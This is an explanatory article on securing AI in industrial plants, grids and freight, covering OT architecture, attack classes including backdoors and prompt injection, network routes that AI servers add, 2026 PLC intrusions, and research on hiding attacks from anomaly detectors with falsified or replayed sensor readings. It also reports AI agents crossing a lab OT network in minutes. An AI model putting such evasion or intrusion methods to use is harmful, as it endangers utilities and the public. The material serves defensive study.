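# Cybersecurity of AI systems in critical infrastructure and logistics

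## Where AI is used in plants, grids and freight, and how it can be attacked

Cybersecurity of AI systems in critical infrastructure means protecting machine-learning models, and the data, software and network links they depend on, in the industries that supply electricity, water, manufactured goods and transport. Operators in these industries use AI to detect faults, forecast demand, predict machine failures, steer vehicles and read documents. An attacker who can change a model's inputs, or the model itself, may be able to hide a fault, halt a process or send goods to the wrong place. The harm depends largely on the equipment that acts on the model's output.

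### Operational technology and office IT

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike information technology (IT), which is used in offices. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and a controller compares the measurement with a target. An actuator, such as a pump, valve or motor, then reduces the difference. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs the actuators directly. Operators monitor and control the whole process through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, and a database called the historian stores past sensor readings.

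The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares OT with IT. OT control loops run continuously, with cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and a late response can be as bad as a wrong one. An office network mostly needs to move a lot of data and can tolerate some delay. An IT department can reboot a misbehaving server, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office components. Many OT devices therefore run operating systems that their vendors no longer patch. Some lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and have no spare memory in which to add them.

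For operational technology (OT), NIST ranks human safety first and protection of the process second, which differs slightly from the rule engineers often use, that availability comes first. NIST also treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, which rules out some habits of office security. For example, disconnecting a suspicious device is sensible when it is a laptop but could cause an accident when it is a controller holding a boiler at pressure.

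The physical consequences can also spread. In one of NIST's examples, a disruption to the microwave links of a power grid's SCADA system takes a large generating unit offline, and the resulting imbalance leads to a blackout that affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment. Most incidents are smaller. In a 2026 survey of nearly 700 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, 34% reported at least one OT incident in the past year, up from 22%, and the share reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13% (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 72% of the incidents caused downtime. These figures cover incidents of every kind, most commonly stolen credentials and ransomware, and do not count attacks on AI separately.

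Plants use interlocks, fixed safety mechanisms that block dangerous actions regardless of the control software's commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically also install a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the control system, though some modern designs let the two communicate. Deceptive inputs to a model can do much less damage when the interlock works, at least for hazards the designers foresaw.

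### AI uses at each level of a plant

The Purdue model describes an industrial network in layers, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, used it in their joint guidance of December 2025 to sort established and potential AI applications by level. The table below gives one application for each level.

| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
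|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings become training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model on the controller flags local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens for one process or line | A model searches SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
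| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and manufacturing execution systems | A model predicts from historian data which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT systems | Language models and AI agents help with workflows that join engineering and business |

AI at levels 0 to 3 consists mostly of predictive models, which take in data and return a number or a category, such as the probability that a bearing will fail within the month. One common kind is the anomaly detector, which engineers train on normal behaviour so that it raises an alarm when readings depart from it.

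Large language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, which is a problem for control systems that need the same response every time. The models can also produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

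An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. If an attacker deceives a model that only gives advice, a person still has to act on the bad advice. An agent may act without a person involved, and the harm is then limited mainly by the permissions its operator gave it.

The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk it lists, a reasonable one, is that a faulty prediction leads it to replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite error, where the model reports a failing generator as healthy, and a risk assessment focused on accidents can easily omit this.

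It is hard to say how many plants use AI in these ways. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., October 2024) reviewed US government reports and other literature on the financial, water and energy sectors. It found no explicit examples of generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in OT, and fairly limited use of older machine learning there, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. Those findings are now dated. By September 2026, Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, was describing early adopters who put AI applications and controllers into live operations. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) wrote that some were exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee gave no numbers, and Dragos sells the monitoring that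 the article recommends.

The available surveys measure neighbouring things:

- Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) gives a figure of 87.7% for respondents using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI, but only for OT cybersecurity. Just 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Security vendors co-sponsored the survey.
- In the SANS survey, 33% were deploying AI or automation tools to cover possible staff shortages, as Muncaster reported. The question did not separate AI from other automation.
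- Across the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. That covers every business activity, offices included.

None of these figures is a sound estimate of the share of plants that use AI in their operations. The 87.7% figure is the easiest to misuse because it includes companies that only have plans to use AI.

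### AI uses in freight and logistics

Parts of the freight business are OT in the strict sense. NIST's guide includes a rail control centre whose SCADA system polls each section of track and can stop a train before it enters a flooded or occupied stretch. But much of the AI in logistics is used for scheduling, forecasting and paperwork.

Routing software chooses the order of stops and the roads between them, given traffic, fuel costs and delivery windows. Arrival forecasts combine a ship's or truck's reported position with weather and congestion, and a port uses them to assign berths, cranes and trucks. Retailers and manufacturers forecast demand to decide how much stock to hold and where. In warehouses, mobile robots navigate with cameras and laser scanners while fleet software assigns their tasks. Language models pull the fields out of invoices and bills of lading, suggest customs codes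 and compare suppliers' bids.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data or commands in or take data out. A water company owns most of the sensors its models depend on, but a freight forwarder depends on position reports from other firms' vehicles and documents from suppliers it may never have dealt with. It cannot simply refuse those documents, because handling them is part of its business. The immediate harm from an attack on freight is usually commercial, such as a missed berth or a misdeclared container, but attacks on warehouse robots and self-driving trucks could also injure people nearby.

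### What attackers want, know and do

NIST (2025) classifies the aims of attacks on machine learning by the property they violate. An integrity attack makes the model give a wrong output, such as when a detector fails to raise an alarm while a tank overflows. An availability attack denies people the use of the model. One type, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that make the model compute for longer than usual, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries. This would slow down an office application, but in a control loop with a deadline, a late output may be useless. A privacy attack steals information about the model or its training data. In a plant, the training data describe how the process behaves. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model may retain short-lived readings such as pressures and flow rates long after they would otherwise have lost their value to a spy. An intruder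 could use pooled operational data to plan a more precise physical attack.

Researchers also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has none. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and watch the outputs. Experiments with white-box attackers show roughly the worst case, but they are less useful for estimating what an outsider could achieve on a first attempt.

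Attackers of infrastructure can also use knowledge of the physical process, and it is safest to assume that serious attackers have some. According to Lee, a group that Dragos calls KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Groups of this kind identify engineering workstations and copy configuration files and alarm data. Even without a model's source code, this information would help an attacker guess what a plant's anomaly detector classifies as normal.

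The main classes of attack are these:

- **Evasion** alters a model's inputs during operation so that it gives a wrong output.
- **Poisoning** alters the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes through a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.
- **Supply-chain tampering** changes a model, a software component or a device before it reaches the operator.
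- **Prompt injection** places instructions in text that a language model reads as data, so that it acts on them.
- **Theft** copies a model's files, reconstructs the model from its answers to queries, or extracts the data behind it.

The classes of attack need different kinds of access. Evasion needs influence over live inputs, while ordinary data poisoning needs influence over training data, perhaps months earlier. Of the attacks on predictive models that NIST surveyed, only backdoor attacks need both. An intruder may also break into the server the model runs on, which is ordinary hacking and calls for ordinary defences. Defences against attacks specific to machine learning are weaker in principle. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Engineers mostly adopt a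 defence because it seems to work, and a new attack can defeat it.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Crichton and colleagues distinguish weaknesses in the AI that infrastructure operators deploy from the use of AI by people attacking infrastructure, two risks that public discussion often conflates. The second risk applies even to utilities that use no AI.

Those attackers have become more capable. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reported that the consultancy Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory, and the models met every objective. Starting from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. CISA has also warned of attackers who use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, according to The IT Nerd's 2026 article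 *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Those scripts exploit old weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet.

Tampering with a plant's detector or its historian has usually required someone who could first find a route through an unfamiliar industrial network. If software can find that route in minutes, lack of skill will stop fewer attackers, and a model that was safe mainly because it was hard to reach will become less safe.

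### How to read a detection score

Much of the evidence on these attacks consists of detectors' scores before and after an attack. To see how the scores work, suppose an anomaly detector at a water plant classifies 10,000 one-minute stretches of data, and an attack is under way in 100 of them. The detector raises an alarm in 80 of those 100 minutes and raises 120 false alarms in the 9,900 normal minutes.

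*Recall* is the share of attack minutes that the detector catches: 80 / 100 = 0.80. The *false-negative rate* is the share it misses: 20 / 100 = 0.20. The two always add up to one. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 / 200 = 0.40. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

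Accuracy would be misleading here. This detector is right in 98.6% of minutes, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%. If an attacker disguised the readings so that the detector caught only 20 of the 100 attack minutes, and false alarms stayed the same, recall would fall to 0.20 and F1 to about 0.17, while accuracy would fall only to 98%.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and they are usually far more common in researchers' test sets than in a real plant. If the original detector ran for a year in which the only attack lasted 100 minutes, its recall would still be 0.80. But at the same false alarm rate, it would raise about 6,370 false alarms, or 17 a day, and its F1 would drop to about 0.02. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives because false alarms distract operators and can lead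 them to shut down equipment that was working properly.

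## The connections that AI adds to an operational network

A model in a plant is useful only if readings can reach it and its answers can reach a person or machine that acts on them. Each of these links may be a connection that the plant did not have before. Most carry data outwards, but they often also let somebody log in from the other end, for instance to repair the software that collects the data.

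### One reading, from pump to recommendation

A pressure sensor on a water utility's pump turns the pressure into an electrical signal. To falsify the reading at this point, an attacker usually has to stand at the pump or change the sensor's calibration, because a traditional sensor has no outside connection to exploit. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility that replaces a worn-out monitoring device with one of these could add an internet link deep inside its network without anyone having decided that it needed one.

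The PLC reads the signal, converts it to bar and compares it with the target pressure. SCADA can write a new target to the PLC, and an engineer's workstation can replace the PLC's whole program. AI that runs on the controller itself is usually a small model trained elsewhere, so the model file and its updates must be delivered to the controller. CISA and its partner agencies expect vendors to also sell devices whose AI can help engineer and modify the control logic. An attacker who took over the update service for such a device might be able to change how the pump runs.

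The reading then appears in SCADA, which operators and engineers can write to. A model that only raises alerts needs permission to put messages on the operators' screens, which is a small addition. But an AI agent needs a tool interface, a program that lets the agent take certain actions, such as looking up a reading or changing a target. The interface has its own login to SCADA, so anyone who can call the interface can do whatever that login permits.

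The historian then stores the 6.2 bar reading with a time stamp. SCADA writes most of the historian's data, and engineers sometimes fill gaps or correct bad values. AI mainly changes who reads the historian. An operator may want the last hour's trend, but a model that predicts pump failures may need years of data from every pump. An outside vendor that trains the model needs either an account on the historian or a copy of its data. The agencies advise operators to find out how vendors reach the data, especially from abroad or through a cloud service.

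The readings next go to a training server, which many plants never had before. The server copies the stored readings, a data engineer marks the periods that came before a failure, and software fits a model to them. Data engineers and vendor staff can write to this server, and anyone who altered readings in the historian before they were copied has also changed the training data. The pump will keep running if the training server fails, so the plant's engineers have little reason to look after the server, and it may well end up in the office network or the vendor's cloud. The finished model then has to go back to the plant. A firewall rule that lets readings out does not cover this transfer, so either the engineers open another connection or somebody carries the file in by hand.

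A model server in the plant runs the trained model. It takes in live readings and returns, for example, the probability that a pump will fail within 30 days. Anyone who can replace the model file, change the settings or send the server data can affect its output. Remote maintenance access to this server also tends to become permanent. A pump manufacturer's technician might need to log in once a year, but models lose accuracy as the process changes, a problem known as model drift, so a vendor that promises to keep a model accurate will probably want standing access.

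Finally, the model produces a recommendation, such as running the pump 10% slower. If an operator decides whether to apply it, the data path ends at the operator's screen. If software applies it automatically, the model server needs permission to write to SCADA, and the path leads back to the pump where it started. An attacker who controls any stage of that path then has some influence over the pump, although the PLC's own limits may still block an extreme command.

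CISA and its partners warn that if a vendor is not transparent, operators may not know that a product has functions that make external connections or change the usual engineering workflow. They suggest asking whether the product can run on the operator's premises without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

### Counting routes in an example plant

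A small example shows how these links add up, counting only those over which one machine can log in to or command the next. It excludes links that only deliver readings, although false readings can also do harm.

Before AI, the plant has an office network connected to the internet. Between the office and the control system is a buffer zone, which engineers call a demilitarised zone: a small network where outside users must stop and log in again before they go further. From there, authorised staff can log in to SCADA, and SCADA commands the PLC. An attacker on the internet has one route:

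- internet → office network → buffer zone → SCADA → PLC

The plant then buys an AI server for predictive maintenance. The vendor manages the server from its cloud, analysts in the office log in to it to see the results, and the server can write to SCADA so that it can adjust pump speeds. There are now two more routes:

- internet → office network → AI server → SCADA → PLC
- internet → vendor cloud → AI server → SCADA → PLC

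The two AI routes have four links each, the same as the old route, but they bypass the buffer zone, where the plant has probably concentrated its passwords, firewalls and logs. The AI server has become a second gateway to SCADA, though its designers may have thought of it only as an analysis tool.

The number of added routes is the number of ways into the AI server multiplied by the number of ways from it to the PLC. (This holds here because no way in shares a machine with a way out.) Small changes to the design therefore have large effects:

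| Arrangement | Ways into the AI server | Ways from it to the PLC | Total routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI server | – | – | 1 |
| AI server receives data but cannot log in to SCADA or the PLC | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI server can write to SCADA | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with a modem so that a contractor can maintain the AI server | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AI server can write to SCADA and directly to the PLC | 2 | 2 | 5 |
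| Both the modem and the direct link to the PLC | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Whether the AI server needs a login to SCADA or the PLC depends on which system starts the connection. If SCADA sends its readings to the server, the server needs no login. If the server logs in to SCADA to fetch the readings, an intruder may be able to misuse that login, even if the arrangement is described as read-only. How much the intruder could do would depend on that account's permissions.

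Risk depends on how hard each route is to exploit and how often the routes are compromised together, as well as on how many there are. Suppose each of the three routes gave attackers a 2% chance of reaching the PLC in a given year. The chance that at least one of them worked would be between 2% and 6%. It would be near 6% if attackers almost never got through more than one route in the same year, and 2% if the routes were always compromised together, for example because one stolen password opened all of them. In practice the routes would differ in difficulty, and one badly configured modem could matter more than everything else in the table.

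The count also understates the importance of the vendor's cloud because it covers only one plant. An attacker who takes over that cloud has crossed the first link at every customer the vendor manages in this way, while one entering through office networks has to break into each company separately.

### Weaknesses in the clouds of solar power vendors

Solar power is the best-documented example of that risk. Panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. According to SecurityWeek, a modern solar plant also has an internet connection, a cloud service for monitoring and control, and usually a mobile app. An AI service that forecasts the plant's output or schedules its maintenance could easily use the same connection.

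In its 2025 study SUN:DOWN, the security company Forescout examined products from six of the ten largest solar vendors and found 46 new vulnerabilities in those of three vendors, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Attackers could have used the flaws to run commands on devices or in a vendor's cloud, take over customers' accounts or gain a foothold in a vendor's own infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaws in Solar Inverters* (2025). The vendors have since fixed the flaws. The flaws were in ordinary software and the study did not test AI models, but it did test the kind of link that a cloud-managed AI product depends on.

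Forescout also catalogued 93 older vulnerabilities in solar equipment and rated 80% of them high or critical. Only 15% directly affected inverters, the devices that handle the power, while 38% affected solar monitors and 25% affected cloud systems. The equipment that owners added to monitor and manage their inverters had far more of the known flaws than the inverters did. Some of the difference may come from where researchers looked, since a web service is easier to examine than a device on a roof.

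Some of the new flaws would have let an attacker control a vendor's whole fleet of inverters and switch them on and off together. Forescout estimated what this could do to the European grid, which normally runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. Earlier research had found that an attacker would need to control 4.5 gigawatts to pull the frequency down to 49 hertz, the point at which grid operators must start cutting off customers. Europe had about 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so the required share is:

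4.5 / 270 ≈ 1.7%

That figure is a share of capacity, and panels seldom produce at full capacity. On a day when they ran at half capacity, the attacker would need about 3.3% of the inverters, and at night there would be no solar output to switch off. The effect would also depend on how much reserve generation the grid had and how fast it could start. But a few large vendors dominate the market, so a single compromised cloud could plausibly give an attacker control of that many inverters. Forescout has an interest in the subject because it sells products that detect vulnerable devices, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

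A vendor's home government may also be able to use the vendor's connections. Forescout found that 53% of solar inverter manufacturers are based in China. CISA and its partners remind operators that a foreign company may have to obey its government's instructions even when they conflict with a customer's interests. A firewall that allows traffic from the vendor's cloud does not protect against commands the vendor itself sends.

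### How intruders reached controllers in 2026

The attackers who disrupted American infrastructure in 2026 mostly connected to PLCs that were directly reachable from the internet, so they did not need a vendor's cloud, an AI server or even an office network.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), advisory AA26-097A, reports that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water systems, energy companies and local governments since at least March. Seven US agencies issued the advisory in April and updated it on 22 July. The group ran the PLC manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers to connect to badly configured controllers. The April version covered PLCs from Rockwell Automation. The July update added models from Schneider Electric and Siemens and described attacks on the modems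 that connect remote equipment. In one reported case, the group put remote-access software on the modems so it could return.

The advisory reveals no new vulnerability. The intruders used the controllers' normal functions, much as a legitimate engineer would, and the network let them.

Once connected, the intruders copied the PLCs' project files, which contain the control program and its settings. They changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning the operators. At one site the intruders kept the logic that ran the process and added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. An interlock that exists only as code in a PLC therefore gives little protection against somebody who can rewrite that code. This is a reason to keep safety systems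 physically separate. It also matters to anyone who plans to let a model adjust equipment and rely on the PLC to reject dangerous commands.

Within days of the July update, on 26 and 27 July, intruders targeted OT at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (The Hacker News, 2026). Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency, although its services continued.

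On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The intruders reached two older Rockwell PLC models over the internet, then changed their network addresses and set new passwords. The utilities could no longer monitor the PLCs and in some cases could not control the equipment connected to them. Some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and some had flooding. The damage at each site depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

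Responsibility for the July wave is less certain than for the earlier campaign. Several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that US intelligence agencies believed Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. But the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that the federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August. The FBI and EPA did not name a country in their notice.

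The FBI and EPA found similar network setups, supplied by third parties, at several of the victims. An attacker who learns to enter one such network may be able to repeat the method at the supplier's other customers. A company that installs the same AI server in the same way at 50 utilities would create the same opportunity. In the July advisory, the FBI and its partners also warn that service providers may depend on internet connections to monitor and maintain OT without being fully aware of the threat to it. AI-based predictive maintenance from a vendor's cloud is one such service. The agencies tell operators to talk to these providers directly.

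For most small utilities, though, a PLC with a public internet address is a more urgent problem than an AI server. In the example plant, such a PLC would add a one-link route, while each AI route has four links. It is hard to say how many plants have either problem. The agencies count compromised devices, including at least 75 in a related Iranian group's campaign that began in November 2023. Their two notices of July 2026 give no figure for controllers that remain reachable, and they do not mention model servers or the tool interfaces that agents use. The notices are good evidence of how intruders get in, but they reveal little about how much AI has added to the exposure.

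### No confirmed attack on AI in OT

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker manipulating or disabling an AI system deployed in OT. The FBI, CISA and EPA describe tampering with PLC programs, screens, passwords and modems, but their accounts do not mention AI models as targets.

The nearest case in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) is different because the AI was only the attacker's tool. In May 2026 Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into OT. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

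The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety. Few plants may have had AI worth attacking, and intruders who can reprogram a PLC directly have little reason to attack a model. Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised. A changed password on a PLC is obvious, but a sabotaged model that wrongly reports that a pump is healthy looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake. CISA and its partners note that it can be hard to diagnose a model's errors or to keep a thorough record of how it reached its decisions. Investigators would need such a record to tell sabotage from error.

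### How quickly an attacker can find a spare route

Booz Allen's October 2026 laboratory test, in which AI agents reached the control network in 16 minutes, also shows how little an attacker needs to know in advance to find a spare route. The test network imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, and Pogorelec reports that the agents started with only the boundaries of its subnetworks. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. In one scenario, an agent found that a single SCADA gateway had live, authenticated sessions with 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified, so control of the gateway gave it access to all of them. An AI server with broad permission to write to SCADA could put an intruder in a similar position. Firewalls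 and segmentation slowed the agents or raised alerts, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the agents often changed their method or found another way in. The 16-minute figure comes from one run in a laboratory where the agents had to wait for human approval before they moved anything, and a real plant may be harder or easier to cross. But a human intruder with limited time might try the obvious route and never notice a contractor's old modem or a model server left over from a pilot project. An agent can try them all with little effort, so operators should assume that an attacker will find every spare route, including those that nobody at the plant remembers.

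## Falsified sensor readings and the models that read them

An intruder who reaches a plant's control network can damage equipment while sending false readings to the people and models that monitor it. The malware Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, did both. It varied the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges, damaging them over time, while replaying normal data to the operators (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025, *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*). The intruders who tampered with American PLCs in 2026 also altered the data on operators' screens. An anomaly detector is harder to fool than a person watching a screen because it compares many readings at once, but those readings are its only source of information about the process.

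### What the attacker has to achieve

An anomaly detector takes in n readings, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and computes a score s(x) for how far they depart from normal behaviour. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose an attacker has opened a valve to make a tank overflow, and the true readings would push the score above θ. The attacker controls a set K of the sensors, or their connections to the detector, and adds a change δᵢ to each of those readings. The attack stays hidden if

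s(x + δ) ≤ θ, with δᵢ = 0 for every sensor outside K

for as long as the tank keeps filling. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) adds a limit on each change, |δᵢ| ≤ ηᵢ, because a simple check on a single sensor would reject an absurd value. The paper also proves that finding the best attack of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is little comfort to a defender, since any attack that keeps the score below θ will do.

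The score usually comes from a model that calculates what each sensor should show. In one common design, the model produces a value x̂ᵢ for each sensor, and the score is the average squared error:

s(x) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An attacker can lower this score by moving a false reading closer to the model's value. A false reading can also change the values the model calculates for other sensors, because each value depends on many inputs. Changing one reading can therefore hide signs of the attack in readings from sensors the attacker does not control, but it can also make a correct reading look anomalous.

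If the false readings reach the PLC as well as the detector, the PLC will act on them and change the process, which may spoil the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research in which the attacker had to send the detector and the PLC the same data. Those researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the system's future states. Feeding the detector from the same signal as the PLC might therefore make attacks harder, although one failed search does not prove them impossible. Most later experiments let the attacker deceive the detector alone.

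### Physical laws that link the sensors

Suppose a tank has a base of 10 square metres. Water flows in at 5 cubic metres an hour and out at 3, so the level rises by (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2 metres an hour. An attacker opens the inlet valve further, which raises the inflow to 8 and makes the level rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If the attacker falsifies only the level sensor, so that it still shows a rise of 0.2, its reading differs by 0.3 from the rise calculated from the flow meters. If the attacker freezes the level reading instead, the difference is 0.5. To remove either discrepancy, the attacker must also falsify the inflow meter, which may then not match a meter further upstream.

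Much of the research on evasion concerns image classifiers. The attacker typically changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, causing the model to misclassify the image. This method is poorly suited to a plant because an attacker seldom controls every sensor. The readings come from several PLCs, sometimes at sites kilometres apart. Tiny changes would also rarely hide a large physical disturbance. However, an attacker can make large changes to sensor readings, because a false flow rate does not look odd to a person the way a damaged photograph does.

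Falsifying sensor readings is also harder than altering a photograph because a plant keeps producing new readings while the attacker works. Many detectors predict the next reading from the previous ones, so each false reading changes the prediction that the next false reading has to match. Zizzo and colleagues found that, because of this, the usual small steps towards a better attack could make it easier to detect. They needed an optimiser that searched for a suitable step size each time.

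*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes a newer attack that searches only among physically consistent readings, because detectors reject data that violate the relationships between sensors. Physical laws restrict an attacker, but a well-informed attacker can also use them to find false readings that will pass detection.

Operators can check such laws directly. An equation that should always hold, like the one for the tank, is called an invariant. Checking it requires no examples of attacks, and an engineer can easily explain the alarm. But every quantity in the equation needs a meter. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports an automated search for invariants on WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The search found seven dependable links involving actuators but no reliable balance of water in and out, because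 no meters measured consumers' demand. The invariants covered only 3 of the 14 recorded attacks. The paper used them to screen training data, whose corruption is a separate problem, but a check on live readings would have the same gap. Operators can narrow it by installing more meters, but each one costs money and needs its own protection.

### Experiments on water systems

Zizzo and colleagues tested whether falsified readings could hide attacks from a detector, using data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research. Their detector was a neural network that predicted each reading from the last 100 and raised an alarm when its errors accumulated. When it monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of 34 physical attacks. The researchers then hid 23 of those 24 by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 sensors. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves,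 for a total of 26 devices, it caught 29 attacks. The researchers hid 27 of them by falsifying readings from an average of 3.74 devices.

One of the attacks lowered the water in a tank too far and set off alarms on four sensors. Falsifying the readings of a single level sensor silenced all four alarms, because the false level changed what the detector predicted for the other sensors. In another method, the researchers sent the detector its own prediction as if it were the next reading. This works well on the falsified sensors but isn't designed to prevent alarms on the others.

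These were white-box attackers who also had an accurate model of the plant. Their few failures came from random sensor noise that they could not predict. However, attackers did not always need full knowledge of the detector. Of the 23 attacks on the flow and level sensors that evaded the original detector, 18 also evaded a newly trained detector of the same design. An attacker who knew the design and had the training data could probably prepare the attack on a copy.

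*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of attacker who falsify sensor readings to hide anomalies from a detector. The white-box attacker cut a detector's recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by falsifying 4 of 82 sensors. The black-box attacker knew only that the plant used some kind of deep learning. This attacker recorded normal traffic and used it to train a neural network that made anomalous readings look normal. With control of every reading, the black-box attacker cut recall to 0.31 on WADI, and from 0.60 to 0.14 on a simulated water network. Sixteen hours of recordings were enough for an effective attack on WADI.

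The researchers also ran both attacks on the live WADI testbed, again with control of every reading. The detector missed all five physical manipulations, though it had caught four of them when they were not concealed. The black-box method produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between the plant's readings. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from these and similar experiments that a high score on clean data is no evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker.

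### Replayed readings and deliberate test signals

A cruder method is to record normal readings and play them back during the attack. Erba and colleagues found that when the attacker controlled every sensor, replay reduced the detector's recall to 0 on the simulated network and 0.07 on WADI. When the attacker replayed fewer than about 95% of the simulated network's sensors, the detector raised more alarms than if the attacker had hidden nothing, because the replayed readings were inconsistent with the live ones. But on WADI, replaying only a few sensors sometimes lowered recall, so the 95% figure is not a reliable safety margin for operators.

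A complete replay satisfies every invariant because the readings came from the plant. The control system could expose it with a test signal, which is a small random change such as opening a valve by an extra 1%. The system then checks that the flow meters respond, and a recording from the day before will not contain the response. The test disturbs the process slightly and adds some wear, and an attacker who can see the signal and has a good model of the plant may be able to fake the response. Erba and colleagues assumed that the SCADA system sent no test signals, so their results do not show how much such signals would help.

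They also mention authenticating the readings cryptographically, and expect that doing so for every sensor would stop attacks between the PLCs and the detector but interfere somewhat with normal operation. An intruder could still attack the historian or the detector's server. Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that a compromised sensor can also attach a valid signature to a false value.

### False data injection in power grids

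Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know. They use software called a state estimator to work out the most likely condition of the grid, including the voltage angles that determine how power flows between places. In a simplified linear form, the meter readings z depend on the unknown state x like this:

z = Hx + e

H is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state x, and e is measurement noise. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings z, then examines the residuals, z − Hx̂, which are the differences between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. Large residuals suggest a faulty meter.

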